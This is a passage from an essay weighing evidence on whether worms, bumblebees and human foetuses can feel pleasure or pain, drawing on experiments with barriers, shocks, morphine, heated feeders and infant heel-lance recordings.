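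Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose diacetyl produces a forward signal of 5, while fructose produces a backward signal of 4 at 2 M and 6 at 3 M. A well-fed worm crosses the 2 M barrier but turns back from the 3 M one. If hunger reduces ASH's sensitivity by a fifth, the signal from the 3 M barrier falls to 4.8, and the worm crosses. These numbers are invented and leave out chance, but Brown and Birch describe the worm's real decisions as a weighted sum of this kind. In some cases, three neurons are enough to compute the sum, two that detect the stimuli and one that receives signals from both.

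The worm can do this without representing food or danger. The smell of diacetyl attracts it whether or not food is nearby, and Brown and Birch find no sign that worms distinguish the smell from the food.

Illness can also affect the decision. In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether worms that had fasted for six hours would cross a barrier of glycerol. Fasted worms crossed more often than well-fed ones, but if they had eaten the harmful bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* before fasting, they crossed about as rarely as well-fed worms. The effect required live bacteria in the worm's gut, and neither dead bacteria nor the smell of live ones produced it.

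Lei and colleagues found a chemical explanation for why infected worms stop taking risks for food, which in a rat we might attribute to feeling too ill to eat. Fasting causes a pair of neurons called ADF to make a receptor for diacetyl. When these neurons detect the smell, they release a moderate amount of serotonin, which strengthens the worm's attraction to it. Infection causes the neurons to make more of the receptor and release more serotonin, which affects different neurons and weakens the attraction. When Lei and colleagues engineered uninfected worms to make a large amount of the receptor, the worms stayed behind the barrier like infected ones.

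As with *E. coli*, the mechanism doesn't rule out feeling, but we can explain what the worm does at the barrier without supposing that it feels hungry or ill.

### Running after a shock

A brief stimulus can change a worm's behaviour for some time afterwards. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) applied alternating current to worms on a patch of food. Before the shock, the worms crawled at about 0.1 millimetres per second. At 30 volts across six centimetres of agar, they sped up to between 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres per second. After a shock of only five seconds, they kept moving faster for another minute and a half.

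If a mouse kept running for minutes after a brief shock, most people would say it was frightened. Tee and colleagues suggest that the worm may have "a form of emotion, akin to fear". They draw on David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs's proposal that emotions in any animal have four features: they outlast their cause, grow with the strength of the stimulus, are positive or negative, and affect how the animal responds to other things.

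The worms kept moving faster after the shock ended, and muscle fatigue alone does not explain why they slowed down. During ten minutes of continuous current, the extra speed lasted only five and a half minutes, but worms that received five shorter shocks with rests between them kept responding for longer. Tee and colleagues also found that mutant worms with defective neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, ran for much longer after the shock, so part of what ends the running is chemical. But a staircase light on a timer also stays on after someone presses the switch, so a lasting response shows only that something in the worm changes slowly.

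The evidence is mixed on whether stronger shocks make the worms run more. A 75-volt shock usually affected them for longer afterwards than a 30-volt one, but most worms slowed down while the stronger current was on, and a minute of it did not increase their speed.

Tee and colleagues infer that the shock has negative valence because shocked worms did not slow down for food as they normally do. The shock therefore influenced the worms more than the food did, but it may only have made them more active. That would be a change in arousal rather than valence, the two axes in Russell's model, and a highly aroused animal may also ignore food. A more direct test of valence would be whether worms learn to avoid a smell that comes just before a shock. Even if they do, the valence might be functional without the worms feeling anything.

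### Learned avoidance and morphine

According to *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity*, worms initially prefer the smell of the pathogen *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to that of a harmless bacterium, but tend to learn to avoid it after experience with the pathogen. Similarly, a person who gets food poisoning from oysters may find their smell disgusting for years.

People describe this disgust as a feeling, but some learning does not require awareness of what is learned. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Ginsburg and Jablonka, mentions experiments in which people learned to fear things they had not consciously perceived. In such experiments, people typically see a picture too briefly to notice it and then receive a shock. They presumably feel the shock, so the results don't show that learning can happen without a felt punishment. The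 invented organism that learned to stretch towards light is a better comparison with the worm, because nothing in its learning had to be felt.

The opioid experiments look more like evidence of feeling, because morphine relieves pain and can cause intense pleasure in people. In *Caenorhabditis Elegans Exhibits Morphine Addiction-like Behavior via the Opioid-like Receptor NPR-17*, Ide, Kunitomo and colleagues (2022) kept worms without food for an hour on plates containing one of two salts. Some plates also had drops of morphine. They then put the worms between the two salts and recorded where they were ninety minutes later.

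Worms given no drug avoided the salt they had been kept with, apparently because they had learned to associate it with starvation. Morphine counteracted this avoidance, generally more strongly at higher doses, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, removed morphine's effect. Mutants without a receptor called NPR-17 didn't prefer the salt paired with morphine, though they still preferred salts paired with nicotine or with methylphenidate, a stimulant. Mutants that couldn't make dopamine didn't prefer the morphine-paired salt either.

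Ide and colleagues measured preference relative to worms that had received no drug. Suppose that after training with morphine, 20 of 100 worms gather near the salt they were trained with and 30 near the other. Their score is the difference as a share of all the worms, or −0.1. If worms trained without morphine score −0.4, the morphine group has a preference of +0.3, even though more of its worms went to the other salt. A drug that merely stopped worms from learning about starvation could produce this result.

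Another experiment is harder to explain in that way. Worms raised on morphine for four days avoided a salt that had been paired with naloxone, which triggers miserable withdrawal symptoms in people dependent on opioids. Naloxone had no such effect on worms that had never had morphine, or on mutants without NPR-17. So worms can learn from the presence or absence of an opioid effect, which is stronger evidence than a change in movement, though this learning needs only a signal that changes when morphine starts or stops acting.

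Ide and colleagues also cite earlier work in which morphine reduced worms' withdrawal from harmful stimuli. In a rat, we would take this as a sign of pain relief, but in a worm the drug may only be blocking a signal, as with plants under ether. Mason and Lavery (2022) point out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that painkillers and hunger also alter the reactions of things they consider non-sentient, such as plants, single cells and spinal cords cut off from the brain.

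*Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* (2026) reports that the common octopus, a promising candidate for feeling pain, lacks the standard vertebrate opioid system. If we used that system as a marker, the worm, which has an opioid receptor somewhat like ours, might look more likely to feel pain than the octopus.

### Heat, sugar and memory in bees

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice similar to the worm's, but the bees could make it before they felt the heat. The researchers tested 41 bees from eight colonies, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always contained a 40% sugar solution, and the other two contained 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Pink squares marked one pair and yellow the other, so a bee could learn which colour went with which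 food. After the bees had used all the feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the pair that always contained 40% to 55 °C.

When all four feeders contained 40% sugar, the bees took about half their meals from each pair at room temperature. When one pair was heated, they took only about 30% of their meals from it. They went to the hot feeders more often when the cool ones had less sugar.

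Sugar influenced the bees' choices more strongly in the heated stage, and Gibbons and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off. But each bee used the unheated feeders first, so it had more time to learn which feeders were better before the heated stage, and this could also have increased the influence of sugar. The statistical evidence for the difference was modest (*p* = 0.039, so if heat made no difference to the influence of sugar, a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time). The extra learning time does not explain why bees avoided hot feeders that were just as sweet as the cool ones.

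This experiment differs from the worm's barrier most clearly in the role of memory. Bees can't tell how sweet unscented sugar water is without tasting it. At first, each bee landed on feeders without feeding an average of 2.45 times per trip. By the last trip, this had fallen to 1.09, which suggests that the bees were using colour or position to choose. Brown and Birch describe a follow-up in which the feeders contained no sugar during the test. The bees still chose in the same pattern, though only ten were tested.

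So a bee's choice depends on what it has learned about colours or places that are not harmful or nourishing in themselves. Information about heat and sugar from earlier visits has to affect how it responds to pink or yellow now. The worm at the barrier, by contrast, responds to fructose and diacetyl that are touching its sensory neurons at that moment. Because the bee chooses before it lands, direct competition between a heat neuron and a sugar neuron would not explain its choice.

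This does not show that the bee felt the heat. Suppose a bee stores one number for each feeder colour: the percentage of sugar it found there, minus 20 if the feeder was hot. A hot feeder with 40% sugar scores 20, so the bee chooses it over a cool one with 10% but prefers a cool one with 30%. Someone could do the same sums in a notebook, and nobody would think the notebook felt heat. Brown and Birch's list of ways an animal could make trade-offs classes this method as a habit learned through an unconscious reward signal.

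They also question whether felt pain would help an animal make careful trade-offs. A stubbed toe makes it hard to think about anything else, and experiments have found that pain makes people worse at simple tasks such as telling high notes from low ones. Pain may take over animals' attention until they deal with it, rather than serve as one factor they calmly weigh against others.

Brown and Birch suggest testing this by comparing how much sugar a bee needs to choose a hot feeder from a distance with how much it needs to stay once it is standing on the feeder. If present pain captures a bee's attention more than remembered pain does, the bee should need more sugar to stay. This would be better evidence than another demonstration that bees avoid heat. However, people sometimes dread a pain more than they mind it when it comes, so an animal that feels pain could also show the opposite result.

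### Rolling balls and grooming an antenna

Evidence that a creature feels pleasure is rarer than evidence that it feels pain. In another experiment published in 2022, researchers in London let 45 bumblebees walk along a clear path to food, with small wooden balls on either side. The bees often left the path and rolled the balls, although they received no food for it. Some did this once and one did it 117 times. In a second experiment, 42 bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and one of another colour did not. When both chambers were empty, the bees preferred the colour they had learned to associate with balls.

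If a young rat did this, we would call it play and assume it was fun. The simplest reward explanation is also less likely, since the bees were not collecting sugar. But natural selection could have given bees a tendency to handle small objects because it helps them get into flowers, and handling them might act as a reward without feeling like one. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* makes a similar point about experiments in which an unexpected taste of sugar makes bees more willing to try ambiguous options. The sugar might cheer them up, or it might only increase their motivation to look for food. I do not know of any comparable experiment with worms. The closest comparison is probably their preference for morphine.

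Bees also seem to direct their response to an injury at the injured part. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched bees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65 °C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees did when touched with an unheated probe. People similarly rub a burnt hand. But a local reflex could also direct grooming to the source of a signal, so this is weaker evidence than the choice between feeders.

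At least one experiment with bees did not find evidence of pain. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) describes how injured honeybees were given a choice between plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine. Bees with a clip pinching one leg drank no more morphine than uninjured bees. Bees that had lost the end of a leg drank more of both, but did not show a stronger preference for the morphine. The injuries may not have hurt, or morphine may not relieve pain in bees.

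### Where the proposed thresholds fall

Several researchers have proposed a level of complexity at which experience begins, or at which we can be confident it is present. Most of these proposals put the bee above that level and the worm below it.

| Proposed threshold | Worm | Bee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited associative learning | Below, on present evidence | Above, or close to it |
| An integrated model of the moving body | Below | Above |
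| Many-layered senses and mapped brain regions | Below | Above |
| A vertebrate brain, or a neocortex | Below | Below |

Ginsburg and Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can form a practically limitless number of associations between stimuli, and between its own actions and their results. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, treat it as a marker that the transition to conscious life has taken place. It has four main parts:

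- The animal can learn about new combinations, for example that a blue circle means food although blue squares and red circles do not.
- It can build one association on another. If a colour has come to mean food, a sound that predicts the colour can become attractive too.
- It can connect a cue with a result that comes after a gap, when the cue is no longer there.
- It can change the value of something it has learned about, for example when a colour that meant food starts to mean danger.

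An animal that can do all this must combine information from several senses, hold it for a while and evaluate it. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* argues that these processes match the features of consciousness, and that sentience first evolved with this kind of learning in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. The inference from these processes to consciousness is the argument's weak point, because a system might combine and evaluate information without feeling anything.

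The worm's known learning is much more limited than the bee's. It can associate a salt or a smell with starvation or illness, but this does not show that it has the whole set of learning abilities. Insects have more of these abilities. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies can connect a cue with a harmful event even when there is a gap between the two, and that various insects can adjust when the meanings of two cues are swapped.

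In 2016, the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron proposed a different threshold. They argue that experience requires a brain that combines information about the body and its surroundings into one model, so that the animal can tell where it is and what matters to it as it moves. They think the midbrain does this in vertebrates, and they find structures with a similar function in insects. A hungry bee can fly back to a place where it found food before, whereas a hungry worm mostly moves around more, without heading for a remembered place. Brown and Birch mention evidence that worms may be able to learn about places, which would make this difference less clear.

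Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt look more at structure. They expect a conscious animal to have elaborate senses, several levels of processing between the senses and the muscles, and brain regions that map the body or the outside world. Bees have compound eyes and brain regions that preserve the layout of what they see. The worm falls well short of these criteria, since it often has only one or two neurons between detecting a chemical and moving.

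On the strictest views, feeling requires a vertebrate brain, or even a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. These views exclude the bee as well as the worm, however well the bee learns. Birds are a problem for the neocortex requirement, because they lack a neocortex and few people doubt that they feel.

### Measuring other animals against ourselves

All these thresholds are based on what humans and other mammals have in common. A worm might fail to meet them because it feels nothing, or because it feels in a way that requires none of these things. Similarly, someone who had only ever seen birds fly might think flight requires feathers, and wrongly conclude that bats can't fly. Inferring the first feeling from present feeling has some of the same weakness.

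*Animal sentience*, a philosophical review, shows how hard this problem is to avoid. Most people think the lack of a nervous system counts heavily against pain in a single-celled paramecium, even though it backs away from acid, but many of them don't think the lack of a neocortex counts heavily against pain in a fish. They need a theory that explains why the first absence matters more than the second, and there is no agreed theory.

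Brown and Birch reply that we have to start somewhere and can correct the list as we go. Researchers can begin with tests that seem plausible, try them on many species, and see which abilities tend to occur together. Scientists often take this approach to things they do not yet understand. If animals that weigh up remembered harm and reward also tend to learn across gaps in time, for example, the two abilities may depend on a common mechanism.

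The reply is a good one, but finding such a cluster would not show that the animals feel, because the abilities might occur together in animals that are more intelligent. To connect the cluster with feeling, researchers would have to return to humans, who can report what they experience. If people could trade off harm against reward just as well when they did not feel the harm, trade-offs would be a poor marker of feeling. Brown and Birch do not know of anyone who has tested this, and it is disputed whether unfelt pains or pleasures are possible.

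Researchers also need examples of creatures that do not feel, to check that a test doesn't count everything as sentient. They often use the worm. *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* does this to argue that many standard signs of pain are invalid. *The conscious nematode*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite. It applies a list of markers that Birch and others used to assess octopuses and crabs, and credits worms with at least four of them: nociceptors, integrated brain regions, responses to painkillers and sophisticated associative learning. By that list's standards, this would be "substantial evidence" of sentience.

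Both arguments start from much the same facts, but one treats the worm's success as a reason to doubt the tests, and the other as a reason to think that the worm feels. Brown and Birch avoid choosing between them by asking how the worm passes. They do not rule out that it is sentient, but they think a trade-off provides little evidence when a few neurons adding up signals can explain it. The same question applies to the other markers. A worm that learns to avoid one salt and a bee that learns the value of several colours might both meet the marker for associative learning, although the bee's learning is much harder to explain with a simple circuit.

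Counting markers can also mislead if the markers aren't independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that bees feel, and that each of three markers is twice as likely in a creature that feels as in one that doesn't. If the markers are independent, finding all three raises the chance to about 47%. If all three result from a single ability to learn and remember, finding all three is little more evidence than finding one, and the chance rises only to about 18%. The figures are invented, but the problem matters for bees, because their choices between feeders and between coloured chambers both depend on learning about colours or places.

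Failing a test of sentience is often weaker evidence than passing one. An animal might have one dull, general feeling that things are going badly without being able to learn about blue circles. For reasons like this, Birch keeps the worm under consideration. He counts adult insects as sentience candidates and nematodes, the group of roundworms that includes *C. elegans*, as "investigation priorities", animals that fall short for now but that further research could plausibly promote. The worm would be much closer to the bee if it learned which smell led to a fructose barrier and then turned away from that smell before touching any fructose, unless it was hungry enough.

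## The human foetus

A human foetus that develops normally will eventually feel pleasure and pain, but nobody can be as sure that a roundworm ever will. Researchers still disagree by several months about when a human starts to feel them, although they have much better evidence about this than about when feeling began in evolution. They can watch foetuses on ultrasound and record the brain activity of babies born months early.

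### The order of development

Doctors count weeks of gestation from the mother's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation. A full-term birth comes at around 40 weeks.

The nervous system develops roughly from the bottom up, according to *When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026). The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, forms at three to four weeks. The first neurons of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, appear a few weeks later. The pathways that will carry signals of harm begin to develop at around seven weeks, according to *Evaluation and Treatment of Pain in Fetuses, Neonates and Children*, a 2022 review. Birch reports that reflexes and spontaneous movements can begin as early as eight weeks, and that nociceptors develop at about 10 to 13 weeks.

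The midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, contains two structures that matter for theories of feeling. The superior colliculus helps an animal turn towards things around it, and the periaqueductal grey helps control pain and defensive reactions. The layers of the superior colliculus are visible from about 16 weeks. By 18 weeks, a needle can slow the foetus's heart. The periaqueductal grey helps regulate this response, so the slowing is some evidence that it is working by then.

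The cortex takes longer to connect. Signals from the body reach it through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The thalamus connects first to the subplate, a temporary layer of neurons just under the cortex, and then to the cortex. *The fetal pain paradox*, a 2023 article, dates working connections from the thalamus to the part of the cortex that handles touch to some time after 24 to 28 weeks. An influential 2005 review by Lee and colleagues dated them to 29 to 30 weeks.

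These dates are approximate because a structure may be visible before it works, and it may work for some time before anyone can detect an effect.

### Whether felt pain needs the cortex

In the early 1990s, doctors at Queen Charlotte's Hospital in London were developing new kinds of foetal surgery. According to Derbyshire and Bockmann's *Fetal pain and abortion* (2020), patients asked whether an injection would hurt the foetus, a question the doctors had not considered.

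Stuart Derbyshire, a pain researcher, was for many years the best-known defender of the view that foetuses cannot feel pain. He argued that foetuses react to harm without the mature cortex that adults use when they feel pain, and that experience also depends on interacting with other people. Birch reports that this theory put the start of conscious experience at about four months after birth. *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, attributes to Derbyshire a figure of about twelve months. Either figure implies that newborn babies feel no pain, which is hard to believe when a baby screams after an injection.

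Most people who think pain requires the cortex don't think it also requires social experience. In 2010 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), a British professional body, concluded that a foetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks, because signals of harm cannot yet reach the cortex. This follows if pain requires the cortex, but the fact that adults use the cortex to feel pain doesn't show that all pain requires it.

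Derbyshire belonged to the group that wrote the 2010 report, but ten years later he changed his mind. In *Reconsidering fetal pain*, Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020) argue that neuroscience "cannot definitively rule out fetal pain before 24 weeks", because newer evidence casts doubt on whether pain needs the cortex, and because the thalamus has working connections to the subplate before it has them to the cortex. They think pain might be possible from about 12 weeks, though without any awareness of being in pain. Such pain would resemble the bare feeling that Stanley attributed to the first conscious organism.

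Some of the best evidence that the cortex is unnecessary for feeling comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most or all of their cerebral hemispheres. According to Sal-Sarria and colleagues, some of these children respond to pain, prefer certain music and treat familiar people differently from strangers. These behaviours are more than reflexes, and many people who meet such a child will find it hard to doubt that the child feels. But these children have fully formed midbrains and years of experience, whereas a foetus's midbrain has barely begun to work at 12 weeks. An immature midbrain may not be able to do what a mature one can do without a cortex, so even if feeling at 12 weeks cannot be ruled out, this evidence does not show that it is likely.

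Sal-Sarria and colleagues also rely on evidence that extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey removes nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several species of mammal. They propose that one system in the brainstem keeps the brain awake and that the periaqueductal grey makes being awake feel good or bad. The evidence shows that mammals need the periaqueductal grey to behave as if they were conscious, but not that this structure is enough on its own for feeling.

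Sal-Sarria and colleagues think the brainstem is enough for experience, but that experience most likely begins in the last third of pregnancy, from 28 weeks. They find the evidence at 15 weeks weak. At 23 to 28 weeks, they find convincing evidence of the necessary structures, but not enough to establish feeling. So people who agree that the midbrain can produce feeling still differ by about four months over when feeling begins, because they disagree about when the midbrain works well enough. Sal-Sarria and colleagues' behavioural evidence for the later date includes interest in new things and withdrawal from unpleasant ones. A roundworm also withdraws, so this behaviour is useful evidence only when combined with what we know about the brain.

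### The professional bodies, and sleep in the womb

The RCOG revised its report in 2022. The college now considers pain before 28 weeks unlikely, and sees no basis for giving a foetus pain relief before an abortion in the first or second trimester. Birch complains that the new report doesn't mention Derbyshire and Bockmann's article, although Derbyshire was again in the working group. In *What we can say about fetal pain*, an undated set of slides, Derbyshire sees no reason to alter abortion procedures or foetal surgery, despite his change of view.

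In the United States, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and a network of foetal surgery centres recommended in 2021 that doctors give the foetus pain relief in all invasive procedures. A doctor could accept both this recommendation and the RCOG's statement, although they seem to conflict, because drugs can reduce two risks of surgery even if the foetus feels nothing. During surgery, a foetus of 18 weeks or more releases stress hormones, which may bring on early labour, and it may also move at a dangerous moment.

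*Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* of pregnant livestock, a 2017 scientific opinion, summarises another argument from the 2010 report, that chemicals in the womb may keep the foetus in a continuous sleep-like state. It would then never be awake to feel anything. If so, a foetus of 28 weeks might feel nothing while a baby born at 28 weeks, with much the same brain, was in pain. Bellieni, Doheny and colleagues (2024), in *Fetal analgesia*, say that this idea has been refuted, and note that the RCOG no longer mentions it. That omission doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but the argument was incomplete anyway, because people have vivid and sometimes horrible experiences in dreams, and a strong enough pain wakes them.

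### Recording the response to a heel lance

Researchers can study babies born early, whose brains are the same age as those of foetuses still in the womb. Hospitals regularly prick these babies' heels to take blood, a procedure called a heel lance, so researchers can study a painful stimulus without adding one themselves.

Fabrizi, Slater and colleagues (2011), in *A Shift in Sensory Processing*, used electrodes on babies' scalps to compare their responses to a heel lance and a light tap on the heel. The researchers first studied 18 full-term babies to find out what a mature response looks like. Both the tap and the lance produced a particular wave within 0.3 seconds, but only the lance produced a later wave, between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds.

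They then looked for these waves in 60 recordings from 41 babies aged 28 to 45 weeks, counted from the start of pregnancy. They also looked for delta brushes, which are bursts of fast activity on top of a slow wave. Delta brushes are common in immature brains and spread over much of the scalp.

| Response | Age of baby | No stimulus | After touch | After heel lance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General burst | Under 37 weeks | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
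| General burst | 37 weeks or over | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Wave specific to the stimulus | Under 37 weeks | Not counted | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Wave specific to the stimulus | 37 weeks or over | Not counted | 9 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

In the younger babies, both touch and the lance mostly produced general bursts, and the lance produced more of them. In the older babies, the bursts were hardly more common after a stimulus than without one, and the specific waves were much more common than in the younger babies. By plotting the responses against age, Fabrizi and colleagues estimated that the change comes at 35 to 36 weeks for the lance and 36 to 37 weeks for touch.

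The lance may have produced more bursts only because it was a stronger stimulus. *Auditory Stimuli Mimicking Ambient Sounds Drive Temporal “Delta-Brushes” in Premature Infants*, a study of 46 babies, reports that clicks and voices can also produce them. A burst therefore shows that something has reached the baby's cortex, but not that it was harmful.

The change is also a shift in proportions, since a third of the recordings from younger babies already contained the wave specific to the lance and a third of those from older babies did not. Only three babies took part more than once, so the study mostly compares babies of different ages rather than following individuals through the change.

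In *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation*, Green, Hartley and colleagues (2018) found a similar change in babies' facial responses. They filmed 105 babies during a real heel lance and during a sham one, with the device turned so that the blade missed the foot. People who did not know which was which then looked for a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a furrow beside the nose. Overall, 69% of babies made at least one of these expressions after the real lance and 24% after the sham. Babies under 32 weeks responded about equally often to both. From about 33 weeks, the real lance clearly produced more expressions.

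Green and colleagues also recorded brain activity in 49 of the babies. They found the specific response to the lance in 27 of 33 babies older than 33.9 weeks, but in only one of eight younger than 32 weeks. This suggests a somewhat earlier change than Fabrizi and colleagues found, though the two teams used different tests for the response.

### What a brain response shows about feeling

By about 35 weeks, most babies' brains respond differently to being pricked and being touched. This doesn't establish when babies first feel pain. The worm's neurons also distinguish copper from the smell of food, but that alone doesn't prove that copper hurts the worm. A younger baby might feel pain without being able to tell it from touch, finding both unpleasant in the same vague way. Or it might hurt only when pricked but lack the control over its face to show it.

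Fabrizi and colleagues' figures on sleep are a further reason for caution. Of the 23 recordings made while babies were awake, 12 contained the specific response to the lance. Of the other 37, 17 did. The response was therefore about as common in babies who weren't awake, so it may be an early step in processing harm that occurs whether or not the baby feels it. (The lance may also have woken some of them.)

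The lack of a specific response is also inconclusive. Electrodes on the scalp mainly pick up activity in the cortex. If the midbrain can produce pain by itself, a baby could be in pain while the electrodes recorded nothing unusual.

*Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers*, a 2026 study protocol, cites brain scans by an earlier team, which found that almost every brain region that becomes active when adults are in pain also becomes active in newborns. The protocol infers that newborns can experience the emotional side of pain as adults do. But *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, reports that painless things can produce similar activity if they are new or attract attention, and that the activity doesn't always increase with the pain a person reports.

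Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pattern of brain activity appears in 90% of adults who are in pain and in 60% of adults who are only startled. Someone who thinks a heel lance is equally likely to hurt a newborn or only startle it, and then sees the pattern, should raise the chance of pain from 50% to 60%. If the pattern appeared in only 5% of startled adults, the chance would rise to about 95%. Researchers can work out the real percentages for adults, who can say what they felt, but to apply them to newborns, they must assume that a newborn's brain works in the same way.

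*Differential maturation of the brain networks* (Jones, Batalle and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar assumption. The researchers compared brain scans of 372 newborns, some born nearly four months early, with scans of 98 adults. They measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of twelve brain regions involved in adult pain. The connections that adults use to locate a pain and judge its strength reached adult levels at 34 to 36 weeks. Those involved in its unpleasantness reached adult levels at 36 to 38 weeks, and those used to interpret it were still incomplete at full term.

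Jones and colleagues conclude that babies born early can register a painful stimulus but are less able to find it unpleasant, and cannot consciously assess it. If they are right, something like sensation without valence may come first in human development. Sal-Sarria and colleagues expect the reverse, that raw good or bad feeling arises in the brainstem before the cortex can identify much about its cause. Leontyev and Stanley have the same disagreement, but scans might be expected to settle this form of it.

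These scans can't, because Jones and colleagues left the brainstem out of their analysis. They also didn't give the babies a painful stimulus, and they scanned the babies asleep but the adults awake. Only 16 babies were younger than 34 weeks. Most importantly, they measured maturity by how closely the babies resembled adults. By full term, most of the babies' sensory connections were stronger than an adult's, so the infant brain is not just a weaker version of the adult one. A baby might find a heel lance awful through connections that adults no longer use much.

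### Surgery without anaesthetic

Into the 1980s, surgeons in Britain and the United States often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. Birch tells the story of Jill Lawson, an American whose premature son Jeffrey had major surgery this way. When she questioned the anaesthetist afterwards, she learned that Jeffrey had been too ill for powerful anaesthetics, and that in any case nobody had ever shown the anaesthetist that premature babies feel pain. Lawson found out that the practice was common and began campaigning against it.

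At about the same time K. J. S. Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, ran a randomised trial that compared light and deep anaesthesia in babies having surgery. The babies under light anaesthesia had a stress response three to five times that of adults. Derbyshire and Bockmann add that a series of trials found that anaesthetics and painkillers were safe for newborns and improved their recovery. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiologists recommended using these drugs for newborns.

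The trials showed that operating on babies without proper anaesthesia was dangerous. Doctors had worried about the risks of the drugs and paid too little attention to the risks of doing without them. The trials did not show that the babies had been in pain. Anand and his colleague Paul Hickey wrote that they could not determine from their data whether babies experienced the nerve activity that harm produced.

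So the anaesthetist's remark was a fair description of the evidence, since nobody had demonstrated pain in premature babies. The mistake was to treat that lack of proof as a reason to think that they felt nothing. The history is a good reason for nobody to make that inference, but it gives us little reason to attribute pain to worms or bacteria. There was always far more reason to suspect that babies feel pain, because they have human brains, cry when hurt and within a few years can tell us about their pains. People have also confidently denied that stones feel pain, and nobody expects them to be proved wrong.

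Researchers still don't fully agree that newborns are conscious. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) polled people attending two conferences in 2025. Of the 247 who replied, 75% thought that newborns are typically conscious, 9% thought they are not, and the rest were undecided. The largest group, 44%, thought consciousness begins before birth but at or after 24 weeks. Another 13% thought it begins earlier, and 29% thought it begins at birth or later.

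Just over a fifth of those registered for the conferences answered, and most of them had never written about infants. Their answers show which views are popular in the field but don't establish that those views are correct. Even so, 87% attributed sensory experience to newborns and the same share attributed emotional experience to them. Few of them can have thought that newborns sense the world for a while before anything feels good or bad.

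### Whether a foetus repeats evolution

Stanley supposed that newborns have little except bare feeling, and took this as a clue to the earliest minds. It is a useful clue only if each individual's development repeats the evolution of its species. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel made that idea famous in the 1860s. He held that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in order, so a human embryo would at one stage resemble an adult fish. If minds developed in the same way, the first feeling in a foetus would repeat the first feeling on Earth.

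Biologists later gave up the idea in this form. Karl Ernst von Baer had already pointed out in 1828 that embryos resemble the embryos of other species, not their adults. A human embryo has folds in its neck that look like those of a fish embryo. These develop into gills in the fish, but in the human they become parts of the jaw, ear and throat, and the embryo never breathes with them.

Evolution can also change the order in which parts develop, or add new parts near the beginning. The placenta starts to form within about two weeks of fertilisation, before the embryo has a heart or limbs, but our ancestors had hearts and limbs for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had a placenta. Anyone who inferred the order of evolution from a human embryo would wrongly conclude that the placenta came first, and could make the same mistake about when pain and pleasure evolved.

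Sal-Sarria and colleagues call the brainstem systems ancient and the cortex more recent, and point out that the brainstem matures first. The evidence for this order of development in foetuses comes from observing them and doesn't depend on Haeckel's theory. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a foetus with a working brainstem has the mind of an early vertebrate. By Sal-Sarria and colleagues' own account, the beginnings of the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain all appear at three to four weeks, so a human embryo doesn't build an ancestor's brain and then add a cortex to it.

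The foetus also lives very differently from any adult ancestor. It gets food and oxygen through the umbilical cord and has nothing to chase or escape from. Stanley thought the first feeling appeared because an organism in danger needed it to survive. A foetus could do without feeling until birth, so if it feels anything earlier, that is probably because its brain is developing abilities it will need later.

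For the same reason, we can't learn from a foetus whether an organism without built-in tendencies could feel. A foetus inherits instructions for building a body that responds in particular ways, often before it needs those responses. Fabrizi and colleagues point out that a foetus of 35 weeks would not normally have encountered anything painful, and conclude that the brain probably doesn't need painful experiences to develop its early pain circuits. The babies they tested, however, had already been pricked with needles. Even a fertilised egg has structural tendencies. Once one sperm has entered, for example, the egg changes its surface in a way that keeps others out.

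If the dates are roughly right, a foetus has its first reflexes at about eight weeks, a month before the earliest that Derbyshire and Bockmann think it might feel pain. We would expect that order if pleasure and pain consist in the furthering or hindering of tendencies. We would also expect it if they are simple felt qualities that need a more developed brain, since any embryo that survives long enough to grow such a brain must have had tendencies from the start.

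## Neurons in a dish and programs that learn from reward

Human eggs, bacteria, worms and bees inherit their tendencies, but people who build a system can choose what it will respond to. Some researchers have connected loose neurons to a video game. Others write programs that learn from a single number, and can read every line of the code. Neither kind of system has ever had to find food or escape from anything, so in some ways both come closer than any wild organism to having no tendencies of their own.

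### A culture that plays Pong

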